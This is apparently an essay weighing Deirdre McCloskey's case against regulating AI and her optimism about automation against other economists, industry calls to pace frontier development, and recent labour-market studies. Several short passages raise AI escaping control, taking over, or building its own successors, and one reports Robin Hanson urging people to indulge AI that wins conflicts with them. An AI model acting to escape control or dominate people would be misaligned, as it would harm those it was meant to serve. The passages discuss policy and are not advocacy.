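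In *The red flag (not that one)*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), uses the history of speed limits to answer the investor Marc Andreessen, who had compared resistance to AI with the Victorian law that made a man with a red flag walk ahead of motor vehicles. Quiggin recounts that Britain scrapped its speed limits for cars in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people there, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year the government introduced and enforced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, and deaths fell by more than 10 percent in the first year. Deaths per kilometre have since fallen by about 99 percent, thanks also to safer cars, better roads and better medicine, and people still drive everywhere.

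His history also partly supports McCloskey. Parliament had aimed the red flag law at steam traction engines, mainly because they might scare horses, and it dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. The early rule addressed a danger that faded, and the useful rules came only after thousands of people had died. A country can learn from such deaths how to regulate cars, but this approach can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from it.

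Atomic bombs could conceivably kill everyone, and governments control them more tightly than almost anything else. No government lets a private company build and sell them. States guard the plutonium and enriched uranium, and most countries without the bomb have promised by treaty not to make one and to accept inspections. If AI resembles the bomb, the precedent favours strict control. McCloskey could reply that only a state has ever dropped an atomic bomb on a city. That is a fair objection to giving governments a monopoly on AI, but it hardly justifies letting anyone build whatever they like.

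### The other writers in the Reason forum

Zach Weissmueller, a producer at Reason, also wrote about nuclear technology, and he made a better case against regulation than McCloskey because he gave costs. He writes that 48 American reactors broke ground and began producing power between 1967 and 1979. Two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, which started up in 2022 and 2023, took almost 17 years and more than $28 billion. He blames extremely risk-averse rules, and complains that the world got too many nuclear weapons and too little nuclear power.

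Weissmueller still proposes light regulation, together with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Strict liability ought to appeal to McCloskey, since it gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to predict anything. But it works badly when the harm is larger than a company can pay for, and it doesn't work at all if the harm leaves no one alive to sue.

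The novelist and astrophysicist David Brin wants AIs to compete and expose one another's faults, as rival lawyers do. Each AI would have an identity so that people could hold it accountable. Mike Godwin, a technology lawyer, compares AI with early nineteenth-century medicine, when patients in an unregulated market could seldom tell good doctors from quacks. He wants a code of ethics in place before deciding whether and how to regulate AI.

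Like McCloskey, the economist Robin Hanson opposes controls on AI, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks that AI may become more capable than people and win conflicts with them, and he urges readers to see such minds as their descendants and indulge them. McCloskey dismisses a takeover as science fiction and does not say whether she would object to one.

### Permission and foresight

McCloskey's best reply to all this is that permission to try things produced the Great Enrichment, and that nobody in 1800 could have predicted which ventures would matter. An official who must approve an invention in advance has to guess at uses that even the inventor has not imagined. If the official wrongly rejects it, nobody finds out what benefits were lost.

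She also distrusts the people who would do the regulating. She told Mounk that asking government to end corporate influence over government puts "the fox in charge of the henhouse". In *Presents*, her 2026 interview at Boise State, she granted that large corporations are "not saintly" but said that "the real danger is from state intervention". She wished students were less afraid of Amazon and more afraid of ICE, the federal immigration agency.

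This argument is strong for hair salons and railways, where most failures do limited harm and mainly hurt the people who took the risk. A bad salon closes and its customers go elsewhere. Trial and error works much less well when a single error could be impossible to recover from. And if officials cannot know what an invention will do, McCloskey cannot know that it will be harmless.

Some of her own principles point toward rules for AI. At Boise State she said that people should be free to do what they want "as long as we give everyone else this permission", and she told Mounk that the motto of early liberalism was "no involuntary masters". A company that accepts a small chance of building an uncontrollable AI imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. If the system escaped control, it would be an involuntary master. McCloskey could accept this and still deny that the chance is large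 enough to matter, but she would then need an argument about AI in particular rather than the example of the bow and arrow.

### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

The 2023 statement was a single sentence that did not explain how AI might cause extinction, which made it easy to mock. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees in July 2026, was more specific. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that it could be slowed if necessary, but they did not call for an immediate halt. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the first count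 of signatures, which later reached 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Automated research is the hardest part of the case to fit into McCloskey's history, because earlier tools such as bows and phrase books did not design improved versions of themselves.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing in September that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, and to pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still rejects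 a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Critics suspect that AI companies support regulation out of self-interest. Amodei writes that his support for regulation gets Anthropic accused of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want to block new competitors. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge in September, before Amodei outlined his legislation. Writers who favour regulation share some of the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace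 the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down.

Weissmueller warned in 2024 that rules only a very large company can afford to follow would protect the largest companies. McCloskey does not mention such regulatory capture in her two pieces, but the charge fits what she told Mounk about lobbyists.

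According to Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Sacks also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so all of them may want a limit that none will adopt by itself. The employees gave this reason in July. Economists usually consider this one of the better arguments for a common rule, and it holds even if some of the companies also hope to profit from the rule. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep Anthropic and OpenAI from writing the law, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

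## Where economists disagree with her on AI and jobs, and the evidence

Economists who reject McCloskey's view of automation mostly seem to argue against the general position without mentioning her. Allies mention her more often. For example, the Café Hayek blog post *I'm Still Not the Least Worried About AI Causing Lasting Unemployment* (2019) cites her for the point that saving labour with robots is no different from what people have done for millennia.

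One criticism of the general position applies especially well to McCloskey. Mother Jones' *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus* (2013) attacked people who reason that workers ended up fine after the Industrial Revolution and will therefore be fine after the digital one. It was a reply to the journalist Tim Lee in a dispute over a column by the economist James Bessen. Malthus thought that population growth would always cancel any rise in living standards, which was roughly right for most of history before he wrote in 1798 and wrong soon afterwards. As a historian of the Great Enrichment, McCloskey has more reason than most people to know that a very old pattern can stop.

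### Acemoglu and Johnson on good jobs

McCloskey has criticised two leading pessimists, the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The Wall Street Journal published her review of their book, *'Power and Progress' Review* (McCloskey, 2023), in June 2023. In it she called Acemoglu a "shoo-in" for the Nobel prize, which he and Johnson shared the next year. Acemoglu and Johnson argue in the book that new technology does not automatically help poor workers, and that governments should steer it, including AI, toward uses that make workers more valuable.

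Her main objection, in the text reposted as Cato Institute's *Power and Progress*, is that officials cannot know which direction is right. She writes that how the Commerce Department would find out "remains a sacred mystery". She also argues that large profits attract competitors, who drive prices down for everyone. For example, downtown department stores lost customers to suburban malls, and then Jeff Bezos reinvented the mail-order catalogue.

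McCloskey concedes that some poor workers "did not benefit in the short run", but says that they have gained enormously in the long run. Most of the people who gained were their descendants. Acemoglu and Johnson quote Mokyr and colleagues, who wrote that, by many estimates, British wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to reflect the higher productivity of the Industrial Revolution.

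Neither Acemoglu nor Johnson now predicts mass unemployment. In an April 2026 interview with Bloomberg, which PropertyCasualty360 republished, Johnson ruled it out, short of another Great Depression, "because we don't do that in the American economy". He expects a net loss of jobs that offer dignity and good pay, which would push many people down from the middle.

His example is driving. Uber and Lyft hurt taxi drivers but created work for other drivers, whereas Waymo's cars replace drivers with machines. One remaining job is closing the door of a stuck Waymo, and the person who does it gets $20 and no health insurance but still counts as employed.

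Johnson also expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies. He said electricity took 35 years to have its full effect because companies had to build new factories to benefit from it. By contrast, he said, people in nearly every part of the world were using ChatGPT within about a day of its release. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the time companies took to reorganise around electricity with the time ChatGPT took to reach users. But McCloskey's largest example, the move out of farming, took two centuries, and few people think companies will need that long to adopt AI.

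Acemoglu set out the theory behind these fears in July 2026 on Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. By automation he means giving a machine a task that a worker used to do. People then do a smaller share of all tasks, so labour's share of income falls. Demand for the remaining tasks may keep everyone employed, and wages may rise, but in his theory they never rise enough to restore labour's old share. Restoring it requires new tasks that people do better than machines. He credits such tasks with much of the fast wage growth between the 1940s and the 1970s, and says that 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans now do is related to them.

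The white-coated workers who monitor robots in McCloskey's 2017 article do new tasks of this kind. Acemoglu said that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers redesigned jobs to create many such tasks when they brought in robots, and that American companies did not. He and the economist Pascual Restrepo found that robots lowered the wages of American workers in manual jobs such as welding and painting. If he is right, some companies chose to create jobs like those in McCloskey's example, and automation alone does not guarantee them.

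The number of jobs involved was small, though. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that usually sides with labour, reviewed the robot research in 2017. It praised the local estimates but thought the national ones rested on unrealistic assumptions, and noted that even those implied a loss of only 40,000 jobs a year. McCloskey's figure for vanished jobs is about 20 million a year, 500 times as many. At 40,000 jobs a year, robots could seriously damage particular towns but could not produce mass unemployment.

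Acemoglu's current position on policy is also harder for McCloskey to attack than the one she reviewed. When Cowen asked him whether a regulator should decide which uses of AI help workers, he answered "Absolutely not." He wants to change the ambitions of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. In 2023, however, he and Johnson had called government subsidies "one of the most powerful means of redirecting technology", and subsidies require someone to choose what to support. The economics blogger Noah Smith agrees with McCloskey on that point. He wrote in Noahpinion's *Book review* that their book did not convince him that innovation needs steering away from automation.

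In 2026 Johnson suggested lowering payroll taxes, because he thinks the tax code favours machines over people. McCloskey's objection has little force against this proposal, since a government can remove a bias against hiring without predicting which inventions will succeed.

### Cowen and Mokyr

In her 2017 Reason article, McCloskey listed Cowen among the "brilliant" economists who think "we're in trouble". In a Japan Times (2017) column that February, he addressed the common question of why automation should be different when the West had managed the move out of farming so well. He replied that the comparison might be right as economics but missed "some central problems" as history. Econlib (2017), a free-market economics site, counted him among the most articulate pessimists in its reply.

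By 2026 Cowen's stated view was much closer to McCloskey's. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg 2026) quotes him telling a conference in New York in May that "AI will not bring mass unemployment." He expects AI to raise American growth only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, because government, health care, universities and nonprofits will be slow to adapt. But he expects it to change most jobs, and thinks Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners are the most likely to lose out. He said they would suffer more from losing status than the winners would enjoy gaining it.

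Cowen has adopted an argument McCloskey once made against him, that labour's share of income has barely fallen. In July 2026 he told Acemoglu that the share, adjusted for pay in company stock, had fallen from 62 to 60 percent, and called this "hardly a tragedy".

Cowen then asked Acemoglu in how many rich countries since the Second World War automation had, on the whole, lowered real wages. Acemoglu named none. He replied that national figures mix automation with other kinds of technology, and that the harm shows up in periods of rapid automation and in particular industries. His answer is reasonable, but McCloskey's claim is about the whole economy, and the historical record still supports it. Cowen also objected that machines and computers themselves create many of the new tasks. Acemoglu agreed, so they disagree mainly about whether AI will create enough of them.

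The predictions of vast job losses come mostly from people who run AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Amodei expects up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. McCloskey's argument is a useful response to such forecasts, but Johnson accepts her conclusion about unemployment and has a different concern, which her argument does not address.

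Of these economists, Mokyr agrees most with McCloskey about jobs. The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?* (2025) reports that on the day he won the 2025 Nobel prize, he said the main concern about the labour market was "not technological unemployment. It's labor scarcity." In November 2026 he said on the podcast that Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI* is based on that investment in AI was "something of a speculative bubble". He still wants innovation to speed up, because ageing populations and climate change are urgent problems.

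His worries are about institutions. He fears that societies are losing their tolerance for heretical ideas, which is close to McCloskey's concern with permission. But he also worries about whether newcomers can still challenge dominant firms, and said that the "power centers" he sees in AI investment trouble him a great deal. In her review of Acemoglu and Johnson, McCloskey takes for granted that high profits will attract rivals. That has happened in AI so far, but a new rival now needs enormous amounts of money.

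### Jobs that never appeared

The most direct test of McCloskey's optimism so far is a November 2026 report on white-collar work, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown 2026). The report's researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, the United States would have about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it has. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," they wrote. "They're not being hired in the first place."

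The researchers work for the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, the partners of RAISE US include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. RAISE US therefore has some interest in finding that AI matters. The researchers are careful about the cause, though, and say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may also have contributed.

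The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, found a gap twice as large using the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9 percent a year and a somewhat different set of industries. A trend line also assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace, which nobody can check.

The timing is another reason to doubt that AI explains all of the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in Levanon's industries peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9 percent by early 2026, while their output kept growing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that November, so something else must have started the decline. AI may still be one reason hiring has not recovered.

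McCloskey could point out that the whole gap, which took years to build up, is smaller than the number of jobs she says vanish every month. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, as she would predict.

Her measure counts jobs that end, so it would also have missed jobs that companies never create. The people who miss out are often young. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was between 3 and 8 percent below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share barely changed. McCloskey blamed youth unemployment in Greece and South Africa on laws that protect older workers, but American employers can shut out young people without such laws by hiring fewer of them.

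*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares new graduates by how exposed their college majors are to AI. For the most exposed group, employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent just after graduation. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Most of these graduates still found work, which fits McCloskey's view, but their lower pay fits Johnson's. It is too early to know whether they will catch up.

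AI's effects may be easier to see in wages than in employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), two researchers at the investment firm Apollo studied 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI, then compared changes in pay and employment there after 2023 with changes elsewhere. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

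This is nearly the opposite of McCloskey's claim that innovation raises real wages, but it is consistent with her claim about jobs. Oddly, the decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, while there was no significant effect on the highest earners, whom Cowen expects to lose. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so AI may not have caused all of the later slowdown.

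### Whether persuasion is safe

McCloskey expects people to move into jobs persuading others. If AI became better than people at persuasion, the jobs most at risk would probably be those in which a stranger makes a single pitch, such as canvassing and telephone sales.

Managers and teachers, who account for much of her estimate, would be safer. Managers have to persuade the same people every week, and those people listen partly because their manager knows their work and can promote them.

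Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, makes the best case on McCloskey's side. In the group's February 2026 podcast *AI and the Human Touch*, he argued that customers often want a person to do the work even when a machine can. His main example is the player piano, which automated piano playing in the 1890s. Bars and hotels still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, the most since the figures begin in 1850. He also recalled that a bar near him where customers poured their own beer went out of business.

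Ozimek expects demand for the human touch to grow as people get richer, as it has for restaurant meals. The number of musicians is weaker evidence than it seems, because the American population has grown about 15-fold since 1850. He also grants that some musical jobs vanished, such as accompanying silent films. Still, a century of excellent recordings has not ended live music, which is hard to explain if buyers always choose the cheapest option.

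Ozimek includes sales among the jobs where people value a human, though he says he has no data on this. He reasons that expensive cars, watches and suits tend to come with better salespeople. But diners who enjoy a restaurant's pianist help pay for the music, whereas companies pay salespeople to persuade customers. If software closes more sales, a company will want the software, even if some of its customers would rather talk to a person. The preference for a human therefore protects sales jobs only where customers dislike the software enough to buy less.

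That probably leaves a good deal of persuasion work for people, especially where whoever wants a human is also the one paying, as with a private tutor or a therapist. Cowen similarly told his New York audience that charisma and physical presence would matter more, and that he now spends more time on mentoring and public speaking and less on writing. This is McCloskey's "sweet talk" again, except that for Cowen its value lies in the presence of a person, while she had expected the talk itself to be scarce.

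### Translators

Translation, an example McCloskey uses herself, is a good test of whether a machine that can do a task also ends the occupation. In the 2024 forum by Brin and colleagues, she compared AI translation to a phrase book. But phrase books never threatened translators because, as she admits, their users sound a little foolish. Current AI translates well enough to compete with professionals.

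Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks translators have survived AI. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Mounk), he said that everybody had expected AI to decimate them, yet the amount of translation work "hasn't dropped according to world labor statistics". He said much the same of customer service agents and programmers, though he acknowledged some evidence of losses among junior staff. He explains this by arguing that most jobs also include a good deal of work that is hard to automate. Reading scans, for instance, takes up only 30 percent of a radiologist's time.

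If translators are keeping their work, they are excellent evidence for McCloskey, since few occupations depend so heavily on something AI does well. But Garicano does not say which statistics he means, and the usual ones are poorly suited to the question. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups translators with interpreters, who work with speech and often have to be in the room. Its survey of employers also leaves out the self-employed, including the many translators who freelance. It would not show that a freelancer had lost half her clients or now corrects machine translations at a lower rate.

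Garicano's own account of farming shows how the translation occupation could shrink later. Food became much cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so farms needed fewer workers. Demand for translation can probably grow far more than demand for food, because most of what people write never reaches readers in another language. Cheap translation will change that, but machines can do most of the extra work too. Human translators will benefit only if clients still want a person to do or take responsibility for some of the new work, such as translating a contract or a novel.
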